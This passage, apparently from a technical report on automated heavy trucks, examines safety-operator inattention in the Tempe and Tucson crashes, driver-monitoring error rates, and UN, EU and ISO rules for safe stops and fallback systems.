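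Favaro and colleagues warn against relaxing operator training as a prototype improves. Some industry guidance allows it, but better software gives the operator less to do. This is a practical concern because Kodiak claims its trucks complete the Dallas–Houston route without the observer taking control, and an observer who has watched dozens of uneventful trips has little reason to expect trouble on the next one.

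Better software can make testing safer even if operators become less attentive. In an invented example, a truck needs an intervention every 10,000 miles and the operator is inattentive 5 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, the operator misses an intervention every 200,000 miles on average. If the software improves to need an intervention only every 100,000 miles, but the operator's inattention doubles to 10 per cent, the operator misses one every million miles, a fifth as often as before. The danger is greatest if developers reduce supervision because of a quiet period that was due to the operator's luck rather than the software.

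### Tempe, March 2018

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system. Its operator had driven the same test route 73 times in automated mode. She had seven hours available for sleep before the drive and had been driving for only about 45 minutes when the crash happened. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. Neither Uber's old shift limits nor its new ones would have ended her shift before the crash.

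| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 42 minutes | A television show began streaming on the operator's phone |
| 19 minutes | She switched the automated driving system back on after a brief period of manual driving |
| About 6 seconds | She looked down towards the phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Elaine Herzberg pushing a bicycle across the road, but never recognised her as a pedestrian |
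| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | She began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A takeover request would have been almost useless by the time the system recognised the danger, because even the alert, well-practised truck drivers on the German test track needed about a second just to react.

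The operator had repeatedly looked away from the road before this lapse. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reported that she looked away from the road for 34 per cent of the trip, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not.

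Other protections had failed or were missing. Uber had disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber's software suppressed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that second, it did not brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent a crash. Uber expected the operator to deal with such emergencies.

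The case proves that a trained person can neglect the task for long periods without her employer noticing, but it doesn't show how common this was. A second operator would surely have noticed a television show playing in the car, but the case doesn't prove that this would have saved Herzberg. The case applies to trucks because the operator's job is the same, but a loaded truck needs roughly twice the Volvo's braking distance, which would have left less time to react.

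### Tucson, April 2022

On 6 April 2022, a truck operated by the developer TuSimple hit a concrete barrier on Interstate 10 in Tucson with a driver and a test engineer in the cab. The two had tried to switch on the automated driving system while it was not working, according to the company's report to NHTSA, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking. The truck turned sharply left across a lane (FreightWaves, *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*). The driver corrected the steering but couldn't keep the truck from hitting the barrier (KGUN 9, *TuSimple reports April crash to NHTSA*). Nobody was hurt.

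The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by CDLLife, gave the more troubling explanation that the truck carried out a left-turn command about two and a half minutes old because the operator had not restarted the system properly.

Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident* reported that TuSimple blamed "a human error", which is only part of the explanation. The two people may have missed a step, but the software also allowed an out-of-date command to move a truck at speed. TuSimple seems to have recognised this, because it grounded its fleet and added automatic checks to prevent the same mistake.

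According to TuSimple (2023), FMCSA closed its investigation without a penalty and NHTSA decided not to open one. Neither decision confirms the company's account of the cause.

The public evidence is much weaker than for Tempe. It comes mainly from the company's own report and press accounts, and includes no second-by-second record of where the two people were looking or when the driver began to correct the steering. The case still shows that a truck can leave its lane and hit something before a person who is ready to intervene can stop it. It also shows that switching automation on needs as much protection as switching it off. Neither a second person nor a camera watching the driver's eyes would have removed the old command.

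### Why the records don't give a failure rate

Calculating how often supervision fails requires knowing how often people needed to intervene and how often they failed to. Developers rarely publish either figure, and researchers can't work them out from two crashes, however well documented.

Violations are easy to undercount. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found that 18 operators had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But Uber checked videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The operator in the Tempe crash had a clean record and had received a performance award, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash.

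Uber also recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Calculating a rate would require the number of miles driven, broken down by whether the car had one or two operators and whether it was day or night. The figures also don't show how often an operator prevented a crash.

Crash investigators see only the failures. In a letter on FMCSA's planned truck simulator study, the NTSB (2022) described four crashes involving driver assistance in cars. The drivers had stopped supervising in all four, and in two they did nothing as a lorry and trailer crossed their path. These crashes show that driver assistance can fail when drivers are inattentive, but not how often inattentive drivers finish their trips safely. The NTSB argues that the lessons apply directly to trucks. That seems right about the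 tendency to stop paying attention, but truck drivers could do so more or less often than car drivers, because they have more training but also longer and more monotonous drives.

### How a system judges attention

A driver monitoring system can observe the driver directly or infer their state from how they drive. A direct system has a camera facing the driver, usually with infrared light so it works at night. Software locates the eyes, nose and other points on the face in each image. It uses these points to estimate which way the head is turned and where the eyes are looking, and to measure how far and how long the eyelids close. It then compares the results over several seconds or minutes with patterns typical of distraction or drowsiness.

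Each signal has weaknesses. Sunglasses or a hand may hide the eyes. Head position is easier to measure, but a driver can look down at a phone without moving their head much. Eyelid closure is a better sign of drowsiness than of distraction, because someone watching a film has their eyes open. Waymo's scale for human observers treats closures of two seconds or longer as a sign that a person is very drowsy, so a system that waits for closures that long may not warn drivers until they are already very drowsy.

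Indirect systems detect inattention from lane drifting, jerky steering or a lack of hands on the wheel. The first two signs can work in manual driving but are useless once automation steers, because they then measure the software's driving. Hands on the wheel are a poor substitute. In the four crashes described by the NTSB, the cars measured attention by small turning forces on the wheel, which a driver can apply while looking elsewhere.

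Even a perfect measurement of gaze would not show what a driver has understood. Favaro and colleagues cite research by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who had their hands on the wheel and were looking at the threat, but misjudged what their automated car would do. Such a driver sees a stopped vehicle but expects the automation to deal with it. Favaro and colleagues also describe local sleep, in which parts of the brain involved in tasks such as steering may be asleep while the person is awake.

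A camera can therefore detect that a safety operator's supervision has failed more reliably than it can confirm that supervision is working. A fallback-ready user is allowed to look away, so the camera must instead be used to assess whether that person could take over if asked, which is harder. Open eyes and an upright posture are necessary for taking over, but they don't show whether someone engrossed in a film could do so quickly and drive well.

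### Misses and false alarms

A monitoring system can miss a drowsy driver or raise an alarm about an alert one. Independent figures for both errors, from tired truck drivers in real cabs, would be far more useful than a single claim of "accuracy". Waymo's framework gives neither figure, and Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that several of its methods need more research to validate them for people supervising automation. The four NTSB crashes are documented failures of steering-based monitoring, but they don't show how often it misses an inattentive driver.

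The framework describes a sensible way to measure the camera's mistakes. When the camera detects fatigue, it alerts the operator and sends the video to several trained people, who rate it independently. Human raters also check every operator from time to time, without knowing which videos are routine and which the camera flagged. Raters can identify false alarms in the flagged videos, but they can find misses only in the routine ones, which the camera did not flag.

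Human raters make mistakes too, so a camera that agrees with them can still be wrong. Self-ratings are no better a standard, because professional drivers seem to underestimate their sleepiness. A stronger test would compare the camera's readings with EEG recordings and with missed signals in a reaction test, using drivers who had not helped to train the software.

Rare conditions create another problem. In a hypothetical example, a camera judges the driver once a minute for 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours of driving.

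| Minutes in which the driver is drowsy | Share of drowsy minutes detected | False-alarm rate in alert minutes | True alarms | False alarms | Missed minutes | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 10 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% | 9 | 500 | 1 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.5% | 90 | 50 | 10 | 35% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.5% | 60 | 50 | 40 | 45% |

In the first row, the camera correctly classifies 90 per cent of drowsy minutes and 95 per cent of alert ones. But 85 per cent of its alarms are false, because the driver is alert for 9,900 of the 10,000 minutes. The driver gets about three false alarms an hour and may start to ignore them or cover the camera. If drowsiness is ten times rarer, as in the second row, nearly every alarm is false.

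A developer can set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but this usually means missing more drowsy minutes, as in the last row. Checking repeatedly helps because drowsiness tends to last. At a detection rate of 60 per cent, the chance of missing five drowsy minutes in a row would be 1 per cent if the errors were independent. Often they won't be, because whatever causes one miss, such as sunglasses hiding the driver's eyes, can persist for all five minutes.

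Human review can also reduce false alarms. If raters confirm 95 per cent of the true alarms in the first row and reject 90 per cent of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, and the share of alarms that are false falls from 85 to 37 per cent. Human review is useful for deciding whether a driver needs a break, but it is too slow to help when a driver falls asleep just before a sensor fails.

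A false alarm that sounds a chime is a nuisance, but one that triggers a safe stop on a motorway could cause a crash. A developer might therefore set a sensitive threshold for the chime and require stronger evidence of inattention before the truck stops.

### What EU and UN rules require

European rules now require driver monitoring in ordinary new trucks as well as automated ones. The EU's General Safety Regulation has required a drowsiness warning in all new trucks since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. The UN rules cover only trucks that have the feature being regulated, in countries that apply the rules.

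| Requirement | When it applies | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU drowsiness warning | Driving above 70 km/h | Warn a driver whose sleepiness is equivalent to 8 or more on the Karolinska scale |
| EU distraction warning | Driving above 20 km/h | Warn a driver who looks down into the cab for too long: 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h upwards, 6 seconds below that |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Monitor whether the driver is engaged, and escalate its warnings if not |
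| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping (Level 3) | Check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over |

The EU drowsiness warning does not need a camera, because the regulation allows a system to assess alertness from how the driver controls the vehicle. This method works poorly when automation is steering. The warning threshold is also high compared with Waymo's guidance, which suggests considering a break at a drowsiness rating of 6.

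The distraction warning is designed to detect long looks downwards, so a driver who keeps glancing at a phone for two seconds at a time may never set it off.

For automated trucks, the General Safety Regulation separately requires a system that assesses whether the driver can take over. Regulation 157 specifies that the system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. When it treats the driver as unavailable, it must warn them at once and issue a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

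A driver who loses consciousness just after giving the required signs could therefore go about 45 seconds without a takeover request, during which a truck at 65 mph would travel 1.3 kilometres. The automated driving system is still driving, so the delay is acceptable as long as nothing else goes wrong. Under this rule, the system can detect a sleeping or collapsed driver, but blinking and head movement do not show that someone is ready to control a truck.

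The United States had no equivalent when the NTSB wrote to FMCSA in November 2022. It had no minimum standards for when a monitoring system should warn the driver, what kind of warning it should give or whether it needed a second sensor. The NTSB had already recommended that NHTSA develop such standards and require monitoring in new passenger vehicles with Level 2 automation. It also urged FMCSA to test head and eye tracking in its truck study, because training alone would not keep drivers attentive.

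## How a truck stops itself when the driver does not respond

A driver monitoring system can detect that nobody fit to drive is at the wheel, but it can only give a warning. If the driver still doesn't respond, the truck has to stop itself safely. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the steps in detail for Level 3 systems that keep a vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h. It covers both trucks and cars, but only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and the two directions of traffic are physically separated.

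### From the takeover request to a parked truck

Suppose a truck is travelling on a European motorway at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, when its automated system reaches the limit of what it can handle and the driver does not respond.

| Time since the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual signal appears, with a sound, a vibration or both | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning gets stronger and includes something the driver can feel | 100 m |
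| 10 s at the earliest | The safe stop begins and the hazard lights come on | 250 m |
| 13 s at the earliest, in most cases | The truck may begin to change lanes towards the shoulder | 320 m |
| About 16 s | The truck is at rest, if it braked hard in its lane | 330 m |
| About 28 s | The truck is at rest, if it made a gentle stop on the shoulder | 510 m |

The regulation sets the times in the first four rows. The last two rows are calculations that assume the truck slows at 4 m/s² in the hard stop. For the gentle stop, they assume it slows at 1 m/s² for ten seconds while it changes lanes and then at 2 m/s².

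For a planned event, such as the end of the approved road, the system must issue the takeover request early enough for the truck to stop safely before the event. In this example, that means at least 330 metres ahead for the hard stop and 510 metres for the gentle one. For an unplanned event, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. Films and games on the truck's own screens must stop when the request is issued, but a film on the driver's phone will keep playing.

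The system may begin the safe stop after ten seconds without a response to its takeover request. It doesn't have to work out whether the driver is asleep, ill or distracted. The camera checks described earlier can trigger the request, and so can unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second. A driver who climbed into the bunk would therefore set off this sequence, so nobody can use the bunk while a truck drives itself under these rules.

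During those ten seconds the system must keep driving. It may slow the truck but is normally not allowed to stop it. The United Nations text allows the safe stop to begin at once after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A single failed sensor doesn't count as severe unless something else also makes the system unsafe. The truck hit by a stone on the motorway trip in the first section would therefore normally drive on its remaining sensors for at least ten more seconds.

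Ten seconds is too short for some drivers in the experiments. In the sleep experiment by Tomzig and colleagues, the average takeover took 16.4 seconds. A truck making the hard stop in the table would already have stopped by then, which is probably better than having a barely awake person drive it at 90 km/h.

With the gentler stop, that person could still take over while the truck was moving. Regulation 157 offers some protection by requiring the system to confirm that a driver who takes hold of the wheel is also attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. But a driver who holds the wheel and brakes harder than the system also takes over, and a startled person might do that. After a takeover, the truck must not switch automatically to driver assistance that keeps it moving, but automatic emergency braking and stability control must stay active.

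During the safe stop, the truck should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder very briefly to jolt the driver into responding, or after a severe failure. During a lane change, the direction indicators replace the hazard lights, which come back on afterwards and stay on once the truck has stopped. The truck may not move off again without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

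The United Nations requirements for the manoeuvre do not include a call for help, even though an unconscious driver needs an ambulance and a truck with an empty cab needs a technician or a tow. UN experts have since drafted broader rules for automated driving, but GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists remote assistance among the subjects left for later. Under a British proposal summarised on the same page, manufacturers could enable automated vehicles to follow police instructions, such as an order to move out of the way, by arranging for someone to intervene remotely or by letting the officer drive. Letting the officer drive would be of little use with an articulated truck unless the officer was qualified to drive one.

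### Stopping for a failed driver and for a failed truck

Some trucks with driver assistance also have an emergency-stop function. If the driver stops responding to warnings, the truck brakes to a halt, usually in its own lane. The function uses the same camera, computer, steering and brakes as the driver assistance, so it may fail if one of them fails. An attentive driver is supposed to take over in that case, but the function does not protect against the driver and the equipment failing at the same time.

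A Level 4 truck has to stop safely without either the driver or the broken equipment, which is often the reason for the stop.

A Level 3 truck under United Nations Regulation 157 falls between these two. After ordinary faults, it must be able to stop without the driver. After a severe failure, the system may no longer meet the regulation's requirements and need only aim to make a safe handover possible. The truck therefore depends most on the driver after the worst failures, when the driver may have almost no time to take over.

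ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of ISO 23793, a standard on safe stops, separates a safe stop from a "failure mitigation strategy". The automated driving system performs a safe stop. A failure mitigation strategy is a vehicle function that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path after the automated driving system has been completely disabled. ISO's definition of a failure mitigation strategy also covers a Level 3 user who has not responded for a long time, but the standard lists the same situation as a reason for a safe stop. Two manufacturers could therefore use different names for the same stop after an unanswered takeover request.

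### Straight stop, in-lane stop and shoulder stop

The ISO standard classes safe stops by how much of the driving the system can still do.

| Type of stop | What must still work | Where the truck ends up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop (type 1) | Brakes | Ahead, possibly across a lane line | The truck doesn't follow a bend |
| In-lane stop (type 2) | Brakes, steering and a way to locate the lane | In a live lane | Traffic behind may hit it |
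| Shoulder stop (type 3) | The same, plus sensors covering the side and rear | Outside the traffic, if there is room | It takes longest and may involve crossing other lanes |

ISO published this part in July 2024. It sets minimum requirements and tests for only the straight stop and the in-lane stop. According to its catalogue entry, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), it applies only to light-duty vehicles with Level 3 to 5 systems. This excludes heavy trucks, so the standard is useful here for its categories, not as proof that any truck can stop safely. Part 2 of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* series covers the shoulder stop. ISO registered that project in August 2024 and was still developing it in November 2025.

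Stopping in a straight line is risky even on a gentle bend. If a truck with half a metre to spare on each side goes straight on where the road curves with a radius of one kilometre, it crosses the lane line after about 32 metres, or 1.3 seconds at 90 km/h. If it brakes from that speed at 4 m/s², it stops after 78 metres, three metres to the side of where it should be. At 2 m/s², it stops after 156 metres, 12 metres to the side. Even on a straight road, a truck pointing one degree off course drifts 1.4 metres during the harder stop and 2.7 metres during the gentler one.

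Braking hard gives the truck less distance in which to drift, but it conflicts with ISO's general principle that a safe stop should be as safe as possible, not as quick as possible, and isn't sudden hard braking. Regulation 157 allows both gentle and hard braking, since it permits stronger braking after a severe failure.

To choose between the three types, a system has to check what still works and what is around the truck. If it can't steer or locate the lane, it can only make a straight stop. If it can do both but can't detect vehicles coming up alongside, it should stop in its lane. If everything needed for a lane change works, it can look for a shoulder and compare the risk of reaching it with the risk of stopping in traffic. Crossing two busy lanes to reach the shoulder might be more dangerous than stopping in a slow-moving queue. The system also has to estimate how long the damaged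 truck can keep going, because a shoulder two kilometres ahead is useless if the power will last only 30 seconds.

The truck may have to switch to a different type of stop partway through, for example if there is a broken-down car on the shoulder it was heading for or if another sensor fails. ISO's classification allows for this, but once a safe stop begins, the system is not allowed to resume normal driving automatically. The standard does not cover how to detect a failure or when to begin the stop. The reason it gives is that many different events can lead to a stop and the industry has no agreed way to classify them.

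Regulation 157 requires the truck to stop where this reduces risk the most in the circumstances, including traffic, weather and system failures. It permits a lane change during a safe stop only if the change can be considered to minimise the risk. Such a lane change is allowed to disrupt other drivers more than an ordinary one. The truck should aim not to make a vehicle approaching in the next lane brake harder than 3.7 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² normally. When the truck moves towards a slower lane or the shoulder, the gap between the two vehicles may shrink from the distance the truck covers in a full second to the distance it covers in half a second, which is about eight metres at 60 km/h.

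### Whether a stop in a live lane counts

Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar whose Stanford commentary is discussed in the first section, asks whether a vehicle stopped in a live lane has reached a minimal risk condition. His proposed test uses two terms. The "attainable" condition is the best the automated driving system can achieve in its present state, including any damage to the system itself. The "expected" condition allows for damage to the rest of the vehicle and for the state of the road, but not for faults in the system.

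If a blizzard blocks a narrow road, for instance, a stop in the lane meets both standards, because no driver could do better. If the automated driving system loses power and has no adequate backup, a stop in the lane may be the best it can do, but it still falls short of what Smith expects. A human driver who has a heart attack may also stop in the lane, but unlike a human, the automated system can be redesigned to include a second power supply.

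Smith acknowledges that the line between the automated driving system and the rest of the vehicle can be hard to draw. The actuator that applies the brake, for example, might belong to either. On a truck built around automation from the start, the two may be too closely integrated to separate. He also says that failing to reach the expected condition is not always grounds for blame, since engineers expect some failures and design for them. Both points make his test harder to use for assigning responsibility, but they matter less for recording results, because a developer can report where each truck stopped and what had broken without deciding who was at fault.

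Standards bodies have tended to use the weaker meaning. In January 2020, the British Standards Institution defined the minimal risk condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June, according to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), the definition had changed to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A truck stopped in a live lane beside an empty shoulder would fail the first definition but could meet the second. Regulation 157 is also closer to Smith's attainable condition, because it counts system failures among the circumstances and lists the vehicle's own lane as a possible stopping place.

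The definition has a large effect on q in the reliability model, the share of safe stops that fail. In an invented example, a fleet makes 1,000 safe stops:

- 900 end on the shoulder
- 15 end in a live lane because the road or the rest of the truck left no alternative
- 80 end in a live lane because the automated driving system was damaged
- 5 never become a controlled stop

Only the last five are failures by the attainable standard, so q is 0.5 per cent. Eighty-five are failures by Smith's standard, so q is 8.5 per cent, 17 times as high. Readers learn very little from a developer's published success rate unless the developer states which stops it counts as successful. For safety, the more useful figure is how often a truck came to rest in a live lane, whatever the reason.

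### What the new UN rules add, and where they apply

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts, a UN Regulation (provisionally number 185) and a global technical regulation (listed by GlobalAutoRegs as number 26), because countries belong to two different agreements. The UN Regulation covers trucks of all weights, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the proposal.

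Both texts call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition", a more modest name than "minimal risk condition". According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or what the final state must be. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It could stop, for example, in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway after taking an exit, or in the nearest parking space. A stop in a live lane could therefore be acceptable.

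One dispute during the drafting was over whether a system with a human fallback should meet a different standard from one without. SAE, the engineering society that defined the automation levels, argued in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that it should not. When either kind of system leaves its operating conditions, it must aim to stop in a safe place and comply with the traffic rules. That is close to Smith's expected condition, although "aim" is weaker than "achieve". The experts had not fully explored how the two kinds would differ in practice and proposed waiting until the next phase of work to explain the differences.

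Stops in unsafe places may also go unreported. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on what manufacturers must report, points out that the regulation requires a report when a system fails to reach the stopped state, but not when the vehicle reaches that state in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define. If that reading is right, official records of failed safe stops could leave out the 80 avoidable stops in a live lane in the example above.

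Regulation 157 contains many fixed limits, such as ten seconds and 4 m/s². The 2026 texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, as the co-chair of the drafting group explained in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This makes sense for Level 4, because no short list of tests could cover every combination of fault, road and traffic, but it makes the quality of the manufacturer's argument more important. A European Commission proposal for the guidance on testing the fallback encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios. It also removes a reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Tests designed without those methods would be less useful for estimating q.

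| Document | What it covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping, including on trucks | Countries that apply it under the UN's 1958 agreement |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems, including those without a driver | The same group of countries, but not before the end of January 2027 |
| Global technical regulation 26 | The same subject | Countries in the 1998 agreement that write it into their own law |
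| ISO 23793-1 | Straight stops and in-lane stops by light-duty vehicles | Wherever a company or a regulator chooses to use it |

Regulation 185 is not yet law. The depositary notice of 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The European Union already has separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022).

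Neither UN Regulation binds Aurora or Kodiak in Texas, because the United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement. Under that agreement, a country is expected to begin the process of adopting a global technical regulation but may decline and explain why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In January, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft global regulation, including on whether it would conflict with American safety standards. China has based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

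### What must still work after a fault

Much of the backup equipment in an ordinary truck depends on the driver. If the electronic brake control fails, pressing the pedal still sends compressed air to the brakes. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with great effort. Neither backup works in an empty cab, so a Level 4 truck needs electronic backups that don't depend on a driver.

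| What fails | What should take over | What happens without a working backup |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer | A second computer | The vehicle can at best brake in its path |
| Forward sensors | Other sensors with an overlapping view | The truck has to brake without seeing what is ahead |
| Side or rear sensors | Other sensors with an overlapping view | The truck must stay in its lane |
| Steering motor | A second motor | The truck can only make a straight stop |
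| Brake controller | A second controller | Only engine braking or the parking brake is left |
| Main power supply | A second supply with separate wiring | The computers, sensors, steering and brake control can all fail together |

The backup only has to work until the truck stops, which takes perhaps half a minute, or a few minutes if the next wide shoulder is far away. A simpler computer may therefore be enough. For example, the main computer can continually send the backup an up-to-date stopping path to follow if the main computer fails. This works for a few seconds even with poor sensors, but the path soon goes out of date as other vehicles move.

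A backup is more likely to have failed unnoticed before a stop than to fail during it. Suppose a second brake controller fails once in 10,000 hours on average. The chance that it fails during a 30-second stop is less than one in a million. But if the truck tests it only every 100 hours, a failure goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average, and the controller will already have failed in about one of every 200 stops that depend on it. Testing every ten hours reduces this to one in 2,000. The driverless truck in the reliability model could fail at most one stop in 1,000 from all causes. Frequent checks are therefore as important as the duplicate part, and UN Regulation 157 requires the Level 3 systems it covers to check themselves continuously.

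A backup part also helps little if the same problem disables both parts. Two computers may share a battery or contain the same software error. A deer strike can destroy critical sensors, as in Smith's example, so it is risky to mount all the forward sensors in one place. Ice can cover every lens on the truck at once. Developers can separate the wiring, put sensors in different places and use sensors that work on different principles, but none of this makes the failures fully independent.

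ISO 23793-1 does not specify how to build any of these backups. For that, ISO refers to two other standards, ISO 26262 on functional safety and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault. A truck could meet ISO 23793-1's requirements for the manoeuvre and still have a weak power supply.

### Air brakes, trailers, shoulders and slopes

Most heavy trucks brake with compressed air, which takes around half a second to apply the brakes. At 90 km/h, the truck travels about 12 metres in that time. Air pressure also holds off the spring-operated parking brakes, so if the air leaks away, the springs apply them. This prevents a runaway truck, but the stop may be abrupt and in the wrong place, and nobody can move the truck until the air pressure is restored. A system that detects a leak therefore has to get the truck to the shoulder before the springs apply the brakes.

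The 4 m/s² limit is also closer to a truck's maximum braking than to a car's. Regulation 157 originally left out goods vehicles. When regulators added them in 2021, they applied a minimum braking performance of 5 m/s² for heavy vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021). A truck that only just met this minimum would use four-fifths of its braking capacity to slow at 4 m/s², even on a good road. On a wet road it might not reach 4 m/s², so developers should treat the limit as a ceiling for good conditions, not a target.

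If the wheels lock on a slippery surface, the tractor can fold towards the trailer or the trailer can swing out into the next lane. Anti-lock brakes reduce this risk, but the system still has to brake gently while steering. A trailer can block the cab sensors' view to the rear, and hauliers may attach a different trailer every day. If the driver can use the system with a trailer attached, the United Nations requires the manufacturer to show that the whole combination meets the rules, including those on detection ranges and vehicle dynamics. The manufacturer must also explain how the truck detects the trailer and declare any limits on the trailer's size.

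A long vehicle needs extra distance to get completely out of traffic. An American tractor and trailer may be about 21 metres long. If it stops on the shoulder three degrees out of line with the road, one end is 1.1 metres closer to the traffic than the other. So the truck has to keep rolling until the trailer has straightened behind it, which requires power, steering and clear space well beyond the point where the cab reaches the shoulder.

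The shoulder may also be too narrow. A typical American interstate has a right-hand shoulder about three metres wide, which leaves 40 centimetres to spare beside a truck 2.6 metres wide. On a two-metre shoulder, at least 60 centimetres of the truck would stick out into the lane. Regulation 157 allows a vehicle to stop on the lane marking if the shoulder can't fit it. This is usually better than stopping entirely in the lane, but developers should count these stops separately from full shoulder stops. Soft ground beyond the paved edge is a poor alternative, because a loaded truck may sink or tip over.

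A truck's load limits how sharply it can move sideways. A loaded truck with a high centre of gravity may roll over at a sideways acceleration of 3 to 4 m/s², and liquid moving in a half-full tank can lower this threshold. Under the regulation, systems should aim for no more than 1 m/s² during a lane change, not counting the acceleration produced by any bend in the road, which leaves a reasonable margin on a straight road. At that limit, moving 3.5 metres sideways takes nearly four seconds, and gentler acceleration would take longer.

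On a 6 per cent downhill slope, gravity cancels about 0.6 m/s² of braking. Braking that would stop the truck in 156 metres on the flat needs about 220 metres on this slope. The system can brake harder, unless a long descent has overheated the brakes. After the stop, the parking brake of a 36-tonne truck has to hold a force equal to the weight of about two tonnes, possibly for hours until help arrives. A system with a map of the gradients could skip a shoulder on a steep slope and use a flatter one further on, if the fault allows it.

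Under the 2023 text of Regulation 157, a vehicle may use the system above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a safe stop. A heavy truck at motorway speed must therefore be able to make an emergency lane change, even though only cars and light vans may change lanes automatically in normal driving. That restriction was due for review by September 2024, and the Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among those that could be amended in June 2026. While the restriction lasts, routine driving under the regulation provides no evidence of how well these trucks change lanes, so manufacturers have to get it from simulation, test tracks and supervised tests.

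## How safe stops have worked in tests and in service

Regulations describe how a truck should stop itself, not how reliably trucks do it. Developers like to publicise demonstrations, but a demonstration proves only that a truck stopped itself once, in conditions its developer chose. In a test programme, engineers cause many different faults and count how often the truck fails to stop properly. A service record covers unplanned faults, in whatever traffic and weather they occur. Some of the most useful service figures have come from a dispute about warning lights.

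### Kodiak cuts a cable

In 2022 Kodiak, then called Kodiak Robotics, tested how its self-driving truck would respond to a staged failure on a public highway. The Drive's *This Driverless Semi-Truck Parks Itself If Systems Fail* describes the company's video of the test. The truck is travelling at 65 mph in the right-hand lane when someone on board, who is not at the wheel, cuts a cable to simulate a sudden loss of contact with the main computer. A separate safety computer detects the interruption, steers the truck onto the shoulder and brakes.

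The safety computer can react quickly because it already has a path to follow. Cannon reports in *Kodiak Robotics clears significant 'driverless' hurdle with fallback system demo* that Kodiak's software works out two paths ten times a second, one for driving on and one for pulling over. At 65 mph the truck covers about three metres between updates, so the fallback path is still recent when the cable is cut.

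Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, said that a fault in any of more than 1,000 components and software processes would trigger the fallback. A minor fault might send the truck to the next exit, and a major one might make it stop right away. If the shoulder was too narrow, the truck would pull over as far as it could.

Cannon reports that Kodiak's system could only stop on the shoulder next to the lane it was already in, so a truck in the middle lane of a three-lane highway could not reach a shoulder. Kodiak planned to add the ability to cross several lanes to stop.

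The demonstration showed that the truck could detect the fault, switch computers, steer and brake at highway speed on a real road. It would also have exposed a design error that disabled the backup every time. But one success provides very little information about how often the truck would fail, since it is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 per cent.

A cut cable is also one of the easier faults to detect, because the messages stop. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong distances is harder to notice, as is a brake controller that accepts a command and then brakes too weakly. Aurora's staged loss of a lidar, described in the first section, has a similar weakness as a test, because a dead sensor is also easier to detect.

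### From one stop to a failure rate

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause faults in a simulation, on a test bench, on a track or on the road. If every stop succeeds, the number of stops determines which failure rates they can rule out with 95 per cent confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Stops needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

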